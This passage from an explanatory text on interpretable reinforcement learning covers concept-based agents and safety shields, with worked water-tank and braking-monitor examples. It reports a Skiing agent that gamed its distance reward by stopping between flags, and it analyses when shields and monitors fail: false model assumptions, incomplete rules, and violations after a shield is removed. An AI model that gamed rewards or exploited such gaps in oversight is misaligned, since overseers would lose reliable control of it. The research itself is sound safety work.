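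A goal written in readable concepts can still be the wrong goal. In Skiing, Delfosse and colleagues first rewarded the agent according to its distance from the next two flags, because it was supposed to pass between them. The agent learned to stop between them instead. Because the reward used readable terms, the mistake was easy to see and correct. Adding a reward for speed fixed it, and the final agent came much closer to the human score than the unguided one.

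None of this enforces a conditional rule such as "never punch while a coconut is falling towards you". A reward makes some behaviour more likely, but the agent can still act against it at any moment. Deleting a button rules out an action in every situation. Enforcing the rule would need a component such as a shield. An engineer could also search the finished tree for any path that ends in a forbidden punch, since a tree has a finite number of paths, but Delfosse and colleagues do neither.

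Deleting an object does enforce one kind of rule, because the policy can't use a value it never receives. This resembles the hospital's rule that a knee grade must not depend on the clinic, and it has the same weakness if another input reveals the deleted information.

### What happens when the objects come from pixels

In the main experiments, the SCoBots had no working detector and instead got the objects and their positions from OCAtari, a tool that reads them from the game's memory almost without error. The scores therefore reflect any performance lost by deciding from objects and relations, but not the further loss that could come from having to identify them in the game's images.

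Delfosse and colleagues simulated a weaker detector by dropping 5% of the objects at random and adding noise to the positions, with a standard deviation of 3 pixels in each direction. Performance dropped noticeably only in Kangaroo. They tested only the neural networks this way, not the decision trees.

Grandien, Delfosse and Kersting (2024), in *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents*, replaced the memory reader with a detector that learns to find objects from unlabelled frames, and converted the action network into if-then rules instead of a tree. Their results in Pong and Boxing separate the effects of the two changes. The table gives average scores over five test games, using the setup in which the fully learned, rule-based agent did best.

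| Agent | Pong (maximum 21) | Boxing (maximum 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Network, objects from memory | 19.0 | 93.0 |
| Rules, objects from memory | 15.0 | 91.2 |
| Network, detected objects | 16.8 | 65.0 |
| Rules, detected objects | 14.4 | 51.8 |
| Pixel network | 16.4 | 90.3 |

The complete readable agent scores 2 points less than the pixel network in Pong and 38.5 points less in Boxing, where most of the loss comes from the detector. Tests with simulated noise had not shown such a loss. One likely reason is that random errors differ from frame to frame and partly cancel out, while a trained detector tends to repeat its mistakes in similar scenes. In Skiing, for example, the detector labelled many trees as the skier.

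The rules were also hard to audit, even though the state they used was explicit. Grandien and colleagues report that there were too many rules, that each had many conditions, and that several with conflicting outputs could apply to the same situation.

Some situations don't fit into a list of objects. Delfosse and colleagues give the example of Ms. Pac-Man, where the player moves through a maze. The positions of the player and the ghosts don't show which corridors connect them, so an agent would need another kind of concept for the layout.

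The form of the description also affects how well an agent plays. In *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026) trained agents on 13 Atari games, again with objects read from the game's memory. On their scale, 0 is random play and 1 is human level. A network that received pixels scored 0.69. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, scored 0.54 when it received each object's position on the screen. It scored 1.10 when it received every object's position and velocity relative to the player's character.

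The relative description contains slightly less information, because it omits the character's own place on the screen. Missing information therefore can't explain the poor result with screen positions. With screen positions, "a cauldron five pixels to the right" is a different input at every location, so the agent has to learn the same response repeatedly. The agent with relative positions was also more robust, losing 4% of its performance on altered games, compared with 30% for the agent with screen positions. A person can read its inputs but can't follow its decisions as they could in a tree, because the transformer is opaque.

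### A second channel beside the concepts

An agent can also have a side channel of unnamed values, here called a *residual*, like the one added to the bird classifiers. SCoBots are built without one to keep them understandable. Zabounidis, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested agents with and without a residual in a game of tag where a team of robots defends a goal against attackers. The concepts were the attackers' positions and orientations, their strategy, which attacker to chase, and whether that attacker was within tagging range.

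The agent without a residual had all five concepts. The one with a residual had only the last three and could use the unnamed values for the rest. Zabounidis and colleagues also adjusted the residual during training to reduce its correlation with the concepts, so that it would not simply duplicate them. In simulated games of two against two, the defenders won this share of the time:

| Agent | Share of games won |
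|---|---|
| All five concepts, no residual | 83% |
| Three concepts with a residual | 51% |
| Three concepts, no residual | 23% |
| Ordinary network without concepts | 19% |

The residual recovered about half of the performance lost to the missing concepts, but results varied between training runs. Some did nearly as well as runs with the full concept list, and others did much worse. In five-against-five games, the agent with a residual won 32% of the time, about the same as the ordinary network.

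The agents then controlled real robots, which moved differently from the simulated ones. The agent with all five concepts won only 25% of its games, because its concept predictions were often wrong. When a program replaced every wrong prediction with the true value, it won 95%. The same correction didn't help the agent with a residual, which went from 10% to 0%. The program couldn't correct that agent's information about position and orientation, which was somewhere in the unnamed values. Each figure comes from only 20 games. The two agents also differed in their concept lists, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the residual.

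With only position and orientation corrected, the agent won 80% of the time on the real robots. Correcting the range and the target as well lowered this to 60%, apparently because the agent then mispredicted the attackers' strategy more often. So a person who overrides some concepts can't assume that each true value will improve the result.

### Fewer labels

A game agent keeps reaching new situations as it improves, so researchers have to keep labeling concepts, whereas they need to label a collection of bird photos only once. When they train the concepts and the policy together, they need a label for every frame, which can mean millions of labels.

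Ye, Milani and colleagues (2025), in *LICORICE*, reduced this with a training method that has three parts:

- It alternates between training the concept predictor and training the policy, so that some labels come from the situations a better player reaches.
- It skips frames at random, because neighbouring frames are almost identical.
- It trains several concept predictors and requests labels for the frames on which they disagree most. If three out of five predict "door open" and two predict "door closed", the disagreement is 1 − 3/5 = 0.4.

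With 300 to 500 labelled frames in three simple tasks, 3,000 in Boxing and 5,000 in Pong, the agents earned almost as much reward as an agent that receives the true concept values. The earlier method of Zabounidis and colleagues used between 1 and 15 million labels on the same tasks. The result shows that agents lose almost no reward by training with fewer labels, but it doesn't show how much reward, if any, they lose by deciding from concepts instead of pixels.

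Agents could play well without predicting concepts exactly. In Pong, Ye and colleagues needed more labels to get the concept error below 25% than to reach a high reward. Each concept in Pong can have hundreds of values, and a prediction that is slightly off counts as wrong, so the errors may have been small. But a rule that depends on an exact threshold could still give the wrong result, even if the agent plays almost perfectly.

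The "human" labels in these experiments came from the games' own code or memory. Ye and colleagues also tried labels from GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from 2024. With these labels, agents earned 83% and 88% of the maximum reward in two grid-world tasks, but less than 25% in Pong, Boxing and a pole-balancing task. In a sample from Pong, GPT-4o got 87% of the concept values wrong. Newer models may well do better.

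### Choosing concepts by the decisions they affect

Someone also has to decide which concepts to include. Experts usually try a list, train an agent, and revise the list. Raman and colleagues automate the choice with an algorithm called Decision-Relevant Selection, which tries to pick concepts so that two states have the same concept values only if they share a best action.

They illustrate the idea with four states in a ring, numbered 1 to 4. An agent can stay or move one place left or right, and it earns 1 point per step in states 1 and 3 and nothing in the others. The agent may know only one yes-or-no concept about its state. "The number is even" is enough for perfect play, because the agent should move if it's true and stay if it's false. "The number is divisible by 3" is true only in state 3, so the agent has to act the same way in states 1, 2 and 4, although it should stay in state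 1 and move in states 2 and 4. The average long-run value is 9.5 with "even" and 9.1 with "divisible by 3".

The performance bound given earlier, 2ε/(1 − γ)², applies here, where ε is the largest difference in any action's long-run value between two merged states. The values in the example fit γ = 0.9. For the even-number concept, ε is 0, so no loss is possible. For the other concept, staying is worth 10 in state 1 and 8.1 in state 2, so ε is 1.9 and the bound is 380, but the actual loss is at most 0.9. The bound is therefore more useful for ranking concept lists than for predicting losses.

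The algorithm searches a large bank of candidate concepts for the k that minimise the loss from mergers, where k is a set limit on how many to use. It gets the action values from an ordinary agent trained beforehand. If those values are off by at most δ, ε rises by at most 4δ. The exact form finds the smallest possible ε, but Raman and colleagues dropped one of its conditions in the experiments as too pessimistic. The version they tested therefore minimises the total loss from mergers rather than the largest single loss, and the guarantee doesn't strictly apply to it.

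Raman and colleagues tested their selection method on five tasks, allowing it to select a quarter of the candidate concepts in each. With true concept values, it beat the best of three simpler selection methods by 159% in pole balancing, 44% in a simulation of insulin dosing, 28% in a grid world and 5% in Boxing, but it did poorly in Pong. With concepts predicted from images, the method or a variant designed for noisy predictions was best or nearly best in all four tasks they tried, including Pong.

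The choice of concepts also affected how much an agent gained from corrections. When Raman and colleagues weakened the agents and then corrected a random half of their concepts, the agents with automatically chosen concepts did best in all four tasks. Their margins ranged from 0.5% in Boxing to 87% in the grid world.

Choosing concepts well can't make up for having too few concepts or predicting them poorly. In pole balancing, scored from 0 to 100, the agent could reach only 38 with two concepts. With three, it could reach 77 if the predictions were 95% accurate, but agents with 85% accurate predictions never scored above 43.

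### Concepts without names

A program can also find the concepts itself, without labels. In *Prism*, Pravetz (2026) trained agents to play Go on a 7-by-7 board. A clustering algorithm then sorted the agents' internal representations of board positions into 64 groups, and a new policy had to choose each move from the group number alone.

Pravetz tested whether the groups affect play by replacing the group number in 500 positions with five alternatives each. The chosen move changed in 69.4% of the 2,500 trials. Because the group number is the policy's only input, this test measures how often different groups lead to different moves. A second test replaced the agent's moves with random ones whenever a particular group came up. For group 16, which covered 15.4% of positions, this cut the win rate from 100% to 51.8%. For the most common group, which covered 33%, the win rate fell only to 90.6%,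 so an auditor who chose a group by frequency alone would have examined one that mattered less to winning.

The bottleneck did not measurably reduce win rates in Go. The strongest agent won 99.1% of its games with the bottleneck and 98.5% without it. But the opponent, a standard Go program, was easy to exploit on such a small board. Another agent won 98% of its games even though its bottleneck put every position into the same group, which made the agent always prefer the same move. A high win rate against this opponent is therefore weak evidence that the groups preserve the information needed to play well.

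These groups have numbers instead of names, and they change considerably when the clustering starts from a different random point. A rule such as "never do this in group 16" has no clear meaning until someone works out what the positions in that group have in common. The causal tests help an auditor find the important groups, but they don't provide the terms needed to write a specification.

The same method failed in Breakout, an Atari game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks. The score per life fell from 15.1 to 0.3, the level of random play. According to Pravetz, this happened because frames in the same group can look alike but require opposite moves, depending on where the ball is heading. SCoBots can avoid this problem because velocity is one of their named relations.

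## Shields computed from an abstract model of the environment

A shield can block a forbidden action, such as a punch by an Atari agent, even if the agent's policy is a black box. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) showed in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* how to compute a shield automatically from a temporal-logic rule and a rough model of the environment. The explicit state is in that model, which is separate from the policy.

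### From a rule to a game

The method starts with an *observer function*, which gives every full state a label. This state abstraction only has to keep the information that the rule and the model depend on. For a water tank, it might keep the water level and drop the temperature.

A *safety automaton* encodes the rule. At each step it reads one label and one action and updates its state, which records the part of the past that matters to the rule, such as how long a valve has been open. Some of these states are marked safe, and a run satisfies the rule if the automaton never leaves them. Such an automaton can only express rules whose violation always shows up after a finite number of steps. This excludes "the car eventually moves on", because the car could still move later, however long it has waited.

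A second automaton models the environment by listing which labels can follow which actions, without probabilities. This abstraction must be *conservative*, meaning that it includes every event that can happen, though it may also include some that never do.

A program then combines the two automata into a game. The environment picks the next label from those the model permits, the system picks an action, and the system wins if the rule's automaton stays in safe states forever. The *winning region* W contains the game states from which the system can avoid a violation whatever the environment does. To find W, the program starts with all the safe states and deletes each one where every available action might lead outside the set. Deleting a state can make others fail this test, so the program repeats the test until no remaining state fails.

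If δ(g, l, a) is the game state that follows state g, label l and action a, the shield allows

{a : δ(g, l, a) is in W}.

Every state in W has at least one such action, so the shield never runs out of options.

### The water tank by hand

Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate this with a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. When the inflow valve is open, 1 to 2 litres enter per second. Up to 1 litre per second flows out whether the valve is open or closed. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and each time the valve changes it must keep the new setting for at least three seconds, to limit wear. The agent's task is to save heating energy, which depends on the water level in a way it has to discover. The rule is:

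*always (level > 0 and level < 100), and always (if open and next closed, then closed for two more steps), and always (if closed and next open, then open for two more steps)*

Waga, Castellano and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments*, write the tank as a model with whole-litre levels from 0 to 100, which makes it possible to solve the game by hand. Levels 1 to 99 are safe. Each second, the level changes by 0, +1 or +2 litres with the valve open and by 0 or −1 with it closed. The game also has to track the valve's setting and whether it has lasted one second, two seconds, or three or more. That gives 6 × 99 = 594 safe combinations. (The game that Alshiekh and colleagues solve has 602 states, including one for failure.)

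Suppose the valve has been open for two seconds and the level is 98. The valve has to stay open for another second, which can bring the level to 100, so this state goes. If the valve has been open for one second at level 96, the tank may be in the deleted state a second later, so this one goes too. The same reasoning removes a few states with a closed valve and a nearly empty tank. After two rounds, nine states are gone and the rest form the winning region:

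| Valve setting has lasted | Winning levels, valve open | Winning levels, valve closed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 1–95 | 3–99 |
| 2 seconds | 1–97 | 2–99 |
| 3 seconds or more | 1–99 | 1–99 |

The level can rise by 2 litres in the first second after the valve opens, and it must then be at most 95 litres, so the shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93. The level can fall by 1 litre in the first second after the valve closes, and it must then be at least 3 litres, so the shield forbids closing the valve when the level is below 4. Alshiekh and colleagues' program computes the same two thresholds.

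Here is a short run in which the agent often chooses badly:

| Second | Level | Valve so far | Agent's choice | Shield's output | Change in level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94 | closed, 3+ s | open | **closed** | −1 |
| 1 | 93 | closed, 3+ s | open | open | +2 |
| 2 | 95 | open, 1 s | close | **open** | +2 |
| 3 | 97 | open, 2 s | open | open | +2 |
| 4 | 99 | open, 3 s | open | **closed** | 0 |

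At second 0 the tank has six litres to spare and the agent has broken no rule. But if the valve opened, the level could rise to 96, 98 and then 100 before the switching rule allowed the valve to close. A monitor that only checks whether a violation has occurred would report nothing until the tank was full. At second 4, leaving the valve open might have done no harm, since 1 litre could have flowed in and 1 litre out, but the shield has to assume the worst case that the model permits.

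### Listing safe actions or correcting unsafe ones

Alshiekh and colleagues describe two places for the shield. A *preemptive* shield gives the agent a list of safe actions before it chooses, so the agent in effect acts in an environment where the unsafe actions don't exist. A *post-posed* shield lets the agent choose and replaces the action only if it is unsafe, as in the run above. It therefore also works on a finished policy that can't take a list as input.

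If the shield replaces an action while the agent is still learning, the designer has to decide what reward to assign to the rejected action. Penalizing it discourages the agent from choosing such actions but doesn't guarantee that it will stop. If the rejected action instead receives the reward that the replacement earned, the agent has no reason to avoid it. In both cases, the shield has to stay on after training.

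The agent can also rank several actions, and the shield then executes the highest-ranked safe one. This keeps the executed action closer to the agent's first choice and lets the agent learn about several actions in one step.

Learning algorithms that are guaranteed to converge keep that guarantee under a shield, because the environment and the shield together form an ordinary decision problem. This requires that the agent can observe the shield's state and that the shield's way of choosing replacement actions doesn't change over time.

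### Returns with and without a shield

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields in four domains and plotted the agents' returns (the rewards they collected) as learning curves.

| Task | Rule | Return without a shield | Return with a shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot on a 9×9 grid | Don't hit walls or stay on a bomb for more than two steps | Reached the maximum, but not when violations carried a large penalty | Reached the maximum, sooner |
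| Robot on a 15×9 grid | Don't hit walls or a moving opponent | Lower; missed the best route | Highest with three ranked actions and no penalty; otherwise missed the best route |
| Car circling a block | Don't hit walls | Rose, but the car still crashed at the end of training | Rose faster, no crashes |
| Seaquest (Atari) | Surface before oxygen runs out; don't surface early without divers | About the same | About the same, no violations |
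| Water tank | As above | Reached the optimum | Reached the optimum much sooner |

Computing each shield for the grids, the car and the tank took two seconds or less. These are small problems. The car's shield, for example, only uses information about which side has a wall less than 60 pixels away.

One reason the shield speeds up learning, even though it limits what the agent can try, is the ranking, which lets the agent update its estimates for up to four actions at once. Another is that crashes end an attempt early. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) measured this in a maze of hidden traps. An agent moving at random crashed after about 12 steps, while with a shield it survived for about 47 steps on average and then reached the goal. The shielded agent therefore encounters the reward early in training and can learn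 from it.

### What the guarantee assumes

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that, under three assumptions, their shield enforces the rule whatever the agent does. They also prove that it interferes as little as possible, in that it blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the model and the observations so far, the action could lead to a violation no matter how the agent continued.

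- The abstraction is conservative. If a faulty valve lets in 3 litres per second, opening it at level 93 can bring the tank to 102. The game even counts any event outside the model as a win for the system, so the shield has no plan for it.
- The labels are correct. If the gauge reads 93 when the level is 95, the shield permits an opening that can end at 101. In Seaquest, the researchers took the shield's inputs from the emulator's internal state, although the agent itself had only the screen. Other shields take noisy sensor readings, as in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023).
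- The specification is complete. The Seaquest rule covers oxygen and surfacing but not collisions, so a perfectly shielded submarine can still run into a shark.

The size of the game is a further limit. Each game state pairs a state of the rule's automaton with a state of the model, so the number of game states is the product of the two state counts, and the model itself grows exponentially with the number of moving objects. Alshiekh and colleagues regard the need for some model as the main downside, but argue that it is unavoidable when an action's safety depends on the situation.

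### When some risk is unavoidable

The water-tank shield treats every possible event alike, however unlikely. In a setting with real randomness, this can rule out nearly every action, and sometimes no completely safe action exists. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, therefore compare probabilities. For each action a, they compute val(a), the probability of a violation if the agent takes a and then plays as safely as possible. The shield allows a if

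δ · val(a) ≤ the smallest val of any available action,

where δ is now a number between 0 and 1. At δ = 1 only the safest actions remain, and at δ = 0 the shield blocks nothing. At δ = 0.5, if the safest action carries a 1% risk, the shield allows risks of up to 2%.

They tested this on Pac-Man, where the player collects dots in a maze while avoiding ghosts. A full model of one maze has about 10⁵⁰ states, mainly because each dot can be present or eaten. The dots don't affect whether a ghost catches the player, and dropping them leaves about 10¹² states. This is still too many to analyse at once, so they looked only 10 steps ahead, built the shield piece by piece and treated each ghost separately. They estimated the probabilities by observing ghosts in smaller mazes. The table gives averages over 300 training games.

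| Maze and ghosts | Time to compute shield | Score without → with | Games won without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9×7, one ghost | 10 minutes | −360 → 535 | 4% → 84% |
| 17×6, two | 18 minutes | −196 → 254 | 4% → 40% |
| 17×10, three | 1 hour | −221 → −41 | 1% → 7% |
| 27×25, four | 5.5 hours | −129 → 340 | 0% → 0% |

The shield improves the score in every maze, but with three or four ghosts, looking ten steps ahead can't keep the player from being surrounded. The unshielded agent was also weak, a simple learner that used three hand-picked features.

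The bigger loss is that such a shield doesn't guarantee that the overall risk stays below a chosen limit, as Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) point out in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*. Their example amounts to a journey in three stages, where the last stage carries an unavoidable 10% risk of a crash. In each of the first two stages, the agent can take a safe road or a shortcut with its own 10% risk. If the limit for the whole journey is 20%, one shortcut is acceptable because it brings the total risk to 1 − 0.9² = 19%. With δ = 0.5, the shield allows the first shortcut because it assumes safe driving afterwards, and then allows the second for the same reason, which brings the total risk to 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1%.

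The original shield enforced the limit and never interfered with a policy that already respected it. Heck and colleagues also prove that no shield of this general kind can do both. Suppose a coin toss sends the agent to room A or room B, each room offers a safe action and a disastrous one, and the limit on the probability of disaster is 50%. A policy that chooses the disastrous action in only one of the rooms is within the limit, but a policy that chooses it in both is certain to end in disaster. The shield has no information about what the agent would have done in the room it didn't enter. It must therefore either permit the disastrous action in both rooms, which fails to enforce the limit, or forbid it in at least one, which blocks an acceptable policy.

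Designers therefore have to choose which property to weaken. Heck and colleagues' "pessimistic" shield is based on worst-case assumptions about the paths the agent didn't take. It enforces the limit, but in their experiments it allowed the same actions as a shield that permits no added risk. Their "optimistic" shield is based on best-case assumptions and blocks only a few clearly dangerous actions, so it doesn't fully guarantee safety. They also built a shield that starts strict and permits more as it collects records of the agent's behaviour, checking after each addition that the total risk stays within the limit. This shield is safe and noticeably more permissive, but it can need a very large number of records.

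### When nobody knows the probabilities

Computing a probabilistic shield requires the probability of each event, which is usually estimated from data. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) replaces each estimate with a range that very likely contains the true probability, and computes the shield for the worst values in those ranges.

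If a simulator tries an action N times without a crash, a simple estimate puts the risk at zero. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use a range whose upper limit in this case is 1 − (τ/2)^(1/N), where τ is the accepted chance that the range is wrong. With τ = 0.05, the upper limit is 31% after ten trials and 0.02% after 20,000. For 95% confidence in all 1,000 transitions in a model at once, τ must be 0.00005, which raises the upper limit after ten trials to 65%.

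Tests on a media-streaming task, a grid world and Pac-Man used between 10 and 20,000 samples for every action in every state. With too few samples, sometimes no shield could be built, because no policy was safe under the worst case. With somewhat more, the shield kept the agent well within the limit, but the agent earned low rewards. With many samples, its rewards approached those earned with a shield built from the true probabilities. With shields built from simple estimates, the agent often earned good rewards from little data but frequently missed the required level of safety.

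This shield also avoids the dilemma of the two rooms. It gives the agent a budget of permitted risk, which the agent must divide among the possible next states before it learns which one occurs. To risk disaster in room A, the agent must assign the whole budget to A, which leaves none for B. Because the policy has to make these allocations, engineers can't attach the shield to a finished black-box policy. They also need a simulator that can try every action in every state, plus either a list of possible transitions or a lower bound on their probabilities.

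Waga and colleagues start without any model. Their program infers one from the agent's experience during training and rebuilds the shield as the model improves. It treats untried actions as safe so that the agent can explore, which means some violations have to happen before the shield can prevent similar ones. In a car-racing task, the method cut the number of training runs with unwanted behaviour by about 77%. In a grid world with a second robot, it cut them only from 6,996 to 5,623, and the trained agent's average reward fell from 0.37 to 0.07. Training on the water tank took 101 minutes instead of 31.

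### When the agent can't see the whole state

A child hidden in front of a school bus gets no label because the agent cannot see the child. Carr and colleagues deal with such hidden facts by tracking the *belief support*, the set of all states the agent could be in, given what it has seen and done. If a robot may be in any of three places, an action is safe only if it leaves the robot with a safe way to continue from each of them. Updating the set requires knowing which transitions are possible, but not how likely they are. If the model includes every possible transition, and perhaps some impossible ones, the shield will reliably keep the agent out of forbidden states. To guarantee that the agent can also still reach its goal, the model must include every possible transition and no impossible ones.

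The number of sets grows much faster than the number of states. One of the six tasks, in which a rover has to refuel on a 6×6 grid, has 270 states and therefore up to 2²⁷⁰ − 1 (about 10⁸¹) possible sets. Using a logic solver avoids listing them all. Each shield took at most a few minutes to compute, but all six tasks were small grid worlds.

Carr and colleagues also tested the effect of removing the shield. They trained agents for 5,000 episodes and, in two of the four conditions, began removing the shield after the first 1,000. An episode can contain at most one violation.

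| Condition | Violations during training | Violations after training |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield removed suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield removed gradually | 27 | 5 |

An agent that has always been trained with a shield never experiences the consequences of unsafe actions, so it has little reason to avoid them once the shield is removed. In the gradual version, the shield was active at random with decreasing probability, which let the agent learn from a few mistakes. A shield is therefore useful as a training aid even if it is too strict for later use, although the gradual version still had five violations, compared with none when the shield was on.

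The shield was too cautious in a task called Evade, where the agent has to escape from a faster robot. It blocked moves that had only a tiny chance of collision, but this barely changed the agent's rewards because the agent usually had an equally good alternative. A shield also doesn't lead the agent to its goal. A randomly moving agent reached the exit in only 8% of attempts with the shield, compared with about 1% without it.

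### When an assumption turns out to be false

Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, add a program that detects events outside the shield's model and rewrites the specification in response. Each specification consists of assumptions about the environment and guarantees that the system must meet as long as the assumptions hold.

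One of their examples is a pump in a mine. The guarantees require the pump to run after high water, to prevent flooding, and to stay off after methane appears, to prevent an explosion. The specification assumes that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, no action satisfies both guarantees.

When that happens, the system pauses the agent, and a learning program weakens the assumption until it fits the observed events. A synthesis program checks whether any strategy can still meet the guarantees. If none can, the learning program also weakens a guarantee, and the synthesis program computes a new shield. In the mine, the repaired rule requires pumping after high water only if there is no methane.

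Georgescu and colleagues trained agents under the original assumption and then tested them in a mine that violated it. "Compliance" means meeting the repaired guarantees. Rewards closer to zero are better.

| Controller | Compliance in the changed mine | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Learning agent, no shield | 0% | −672 |
| Learning agent, fixed shield | 0% | −747 |
| Learning agent, repaired shield | 100% | −765 |
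| Fixed program written from the repaired rule | 100% | −1,018 |

The repaired shield reduces reward only slightly, but its perfect score is for following a weaker rule that allows the mine to flood while methane is present. Weakening the methane rule would also have removed the conflict, with far worse consequences, so a person needs to review the choice. The repair gives that person a readable line of logic to check, but the program detects a false assumption only after something has contradicted it.

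Georgescu and colleagues ran a similar test in Seaquest, where oxygen, once it fell to a certain level, ran out twice as fast as the model assumed. Agents with the fixed shield ran out of oxygen in every test and scored 0, while those with the repaired shield never ran out and scored 59. Agents with a shield built in advance from the correct model scored 76, but results varied so much between runs that the difference between 59 and 76 may be due to chance. The repair kept the oxygen rule by dropping some goals, such as reaching certain depths. They warn that the repair process could become too slow for large specifications or frequent changes.

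### Forty-three rules for Atari agents

Most of these studies enforce one or two rules in an environment chosen for the purpose. Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues (2021), in *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience*, instead wrote 43 rules for about 30 Atari games and checked whether well-trained agents already followed them. The rules range from "don't lose a life" to "don't let the gun overheat" in the shooting game Assault.

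Writing the rules mostly meant linking their terms to data from the game. The emulator reports lives and points, so rules about those were easy to write. The other rules needed code that looked for particular colours in particular places on the screen or followed objects across it. The researchers found these rules by far the most laborious and error-prone to write. They had considered reading the game's memory instead, but even simple properties were hard to interpret there.

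Seven trained agents played each game from 30 different starting points. Of the 301 combinations of agent and rule, only 72 were free of violations. Of the 43 rules, 24 were broken at least once by every agent, and only four were broken by none. Three of those four were rules that an agent has to follow to score at all, such as hitting at least one pin in Bowling. Some agents never lost a life in certain games, yet all of them let the gun overheat, which a player can avoid by briefly not firing. Agents with higher scores tended to be safer (correlation 0.69), but a high score did not guarantee that an agent followed any particular rule.

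To enforce the rules, Giacobbe and colleagues used the emulator itself as the model. Before each action, their shield runs the game a few steps ahead and rejects the action if every continuation leads to a violation. Using the emulator removes any doubt about whether the abstraction is conservative, but the guarantee covers only those few steps. In the water tank example, a shield that looked two seconds ahead would allow the valve to open at level 94.

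With five steps of foresight, the shield eliminated all violations of the rules that depend only on very recent actions, without retraining the agents. It did not reduce violations of many other rules. One agent broke 26 of the 43 rules in every run, with or without the shield. In Bowling, the agent throws the ball hundreds of frames before it misses the pins, and the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with each step the shield looks ahead. With 18 possible actions, the shield may have to check 18⁵ sequences (about 1.9 million) for five steps and about 3.6 trillion for ten. It usually checks far fewer, because it tries the agent's own plan first and searches for alternatives only if that plan fails.

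The shielded agents scored only slightly higher on average than the unshielded ones. Giacobbe and colleagues take this as an explanation for the violations, since training for the score does little to teach an agent a rule that hardly affects the score.

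## Policies that see pixels while a monitor sees detected objects

Most of the shields described so far got the positions of objects from a simulator's internal state, but a robot has to work them out from a camera. *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (Hunt, Fulton and colleagues, 2020) presents a system for this case called Verifiably Safe Reinforcement Learning (VSRL). Its policy learns from whole images. A separate detector extracts only the positions of objects that matter for safety, and a monitor uses those positions to check each action.

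### One action, step by step

Engineers prepare the detector and the monitor before the agent starts learning. Training the detector requires only one picture of each safety-relevant object and one of the background. A program pastes the objects onto the background at random places and angles, so it can produce any number of training images with known object positions.

The monitor comes from a safety proof. Engineers describe the starting conditions, the choices a safe controller may make, and the equations of motion. They use KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine discrete decisions with continuous motion, to prove that the system stays safe however often it makes a permitted choice and then moves. The monitor checks each choice against the proof's condition for a permitted choice.

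Each action then goes through four steps:

1. The policy receives the image and proposes an action.
2. The detector turns the same image into a list of positions.
3. The monitor tests the action against those positions.
4. If the action passes, the agent executes it. If not, the program picks one of the actions that do pass, each with equal probability.

A random replacement makes the result of proposing an unsafe action less predictable, which Hunt and colleagues expect the agent to learn to avoid.

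They prove two theorems under four assumptions:

- The detector places every safety-relevant object within a known distance ε of its true position, and the number of such objects has a known upper limit.
- The agent starts in a safe state and, as long as it takes only safe actions, always has another one available.
- The equations of motion allow every movement that can occur.
- The simplified controller in the proof covers everything the shielded agent can do.

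The first theorem is that every state the agent reaches is then safe, even during training. The second is that if the learning algorithm would find the best policy without the monitor, it finds the best safe policy when the monitor is added. As in Alshiekh and colleagues' convergence result, the proof treats the environment and the monitor as one environment, in which every safe policy earns the same reward as in the original. A safe policy here is one whose every action the monitor would permit, so an overcautious monitor still lowers the best achievable reward.

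### How detector error lowers the permitted speed

Hunt and colleagues illustrate the monitor with a vehicle approaching a fixed obstacle. Each detected position is off by at most ε/2, so the detected gap d between the two is off by at most ε. The vehicle moves at speed v, can brake at a rate B, and chooses a new acceleration a at least every T seconds. The monitor permits a only if

2B(d − ε) > v² + (a + B)(aT² + 2Tv).

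Dividing by 2B and rearranging gives a more readable form:

d − ε > (vT + aT²/2) + (v + aT)²/(2B).

The first term on the right is the distance the vehicle covers before its next decision, and the second is the distance it then needs to stop. The monitor therefore permits an action only if the vehicle could still stop in time even if the true gap is ε shorter than the detected one.

Suppose the vehicle is moving at 14 m/s, about 50 km/h, and detects an obstacle 30 metres ahead. It brakes at 5 m/s² and chooses an action every half second. If it accelerates at 2 m/s², it covers 7.25 metres in the next half second and reaches 15 m/s, from which it needs 22.5 metres to stop. The total is 29.75 metres, which is just short of the obstacle if the detector is perfect. With ε = 2, the obstacle may be only 28 metres away, so the monitor blocks the acceleration. Holding the speed for half a second and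 then braking takes 7 + 19.6 = 26.6 metres, so the monitor allows it.

The table gives the speeds, in m/s, below which the monitor permits each choice at a detected gap of 30 metres.

| Error bound ε | Accelerate at 2 m/s² | Hold speed | Brake fully |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 14.1 | 15.0 | 17.3 |
| 1 m | 13.8 | 14.7 | 17.0 |
| 2 m | 13.5 | 14.4 | 16.7 |
| 5 m | 12.6 | 13.5 | 15.8 |
| 10 m | 10.9 | 11.9 | 14.1 |
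| 20 m | 6.9 | 7.8 | 10.0 |

Above the speeds in the last column, even full braking fails the test, so the monitor has no action left to allow. The second assumption rules out such states.

The same detection error lowers the vehicle's permitted speed more at short range. If the detected gap is 10 metres, raising ε from 0 to 5 metres cuts that speed from 7.8 to 5.0 m/s, or by 36%. At 30 metres, the cut is 10%. A worse detector therefore makes the vehicle slower but no less safe, provided that the engineers know how large the detector's errors can be.

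### Violations and reward in four tasks

Hunt and colleagues compared VSRL with PPO, the same learning algorithm without a monitor. The table gives medians over at least four runs.

| Task | Do reward and safety agree? | Unsafe actions, PPO → VSRL | Final reward, PPO → VSRL |
|---|---|---|---|
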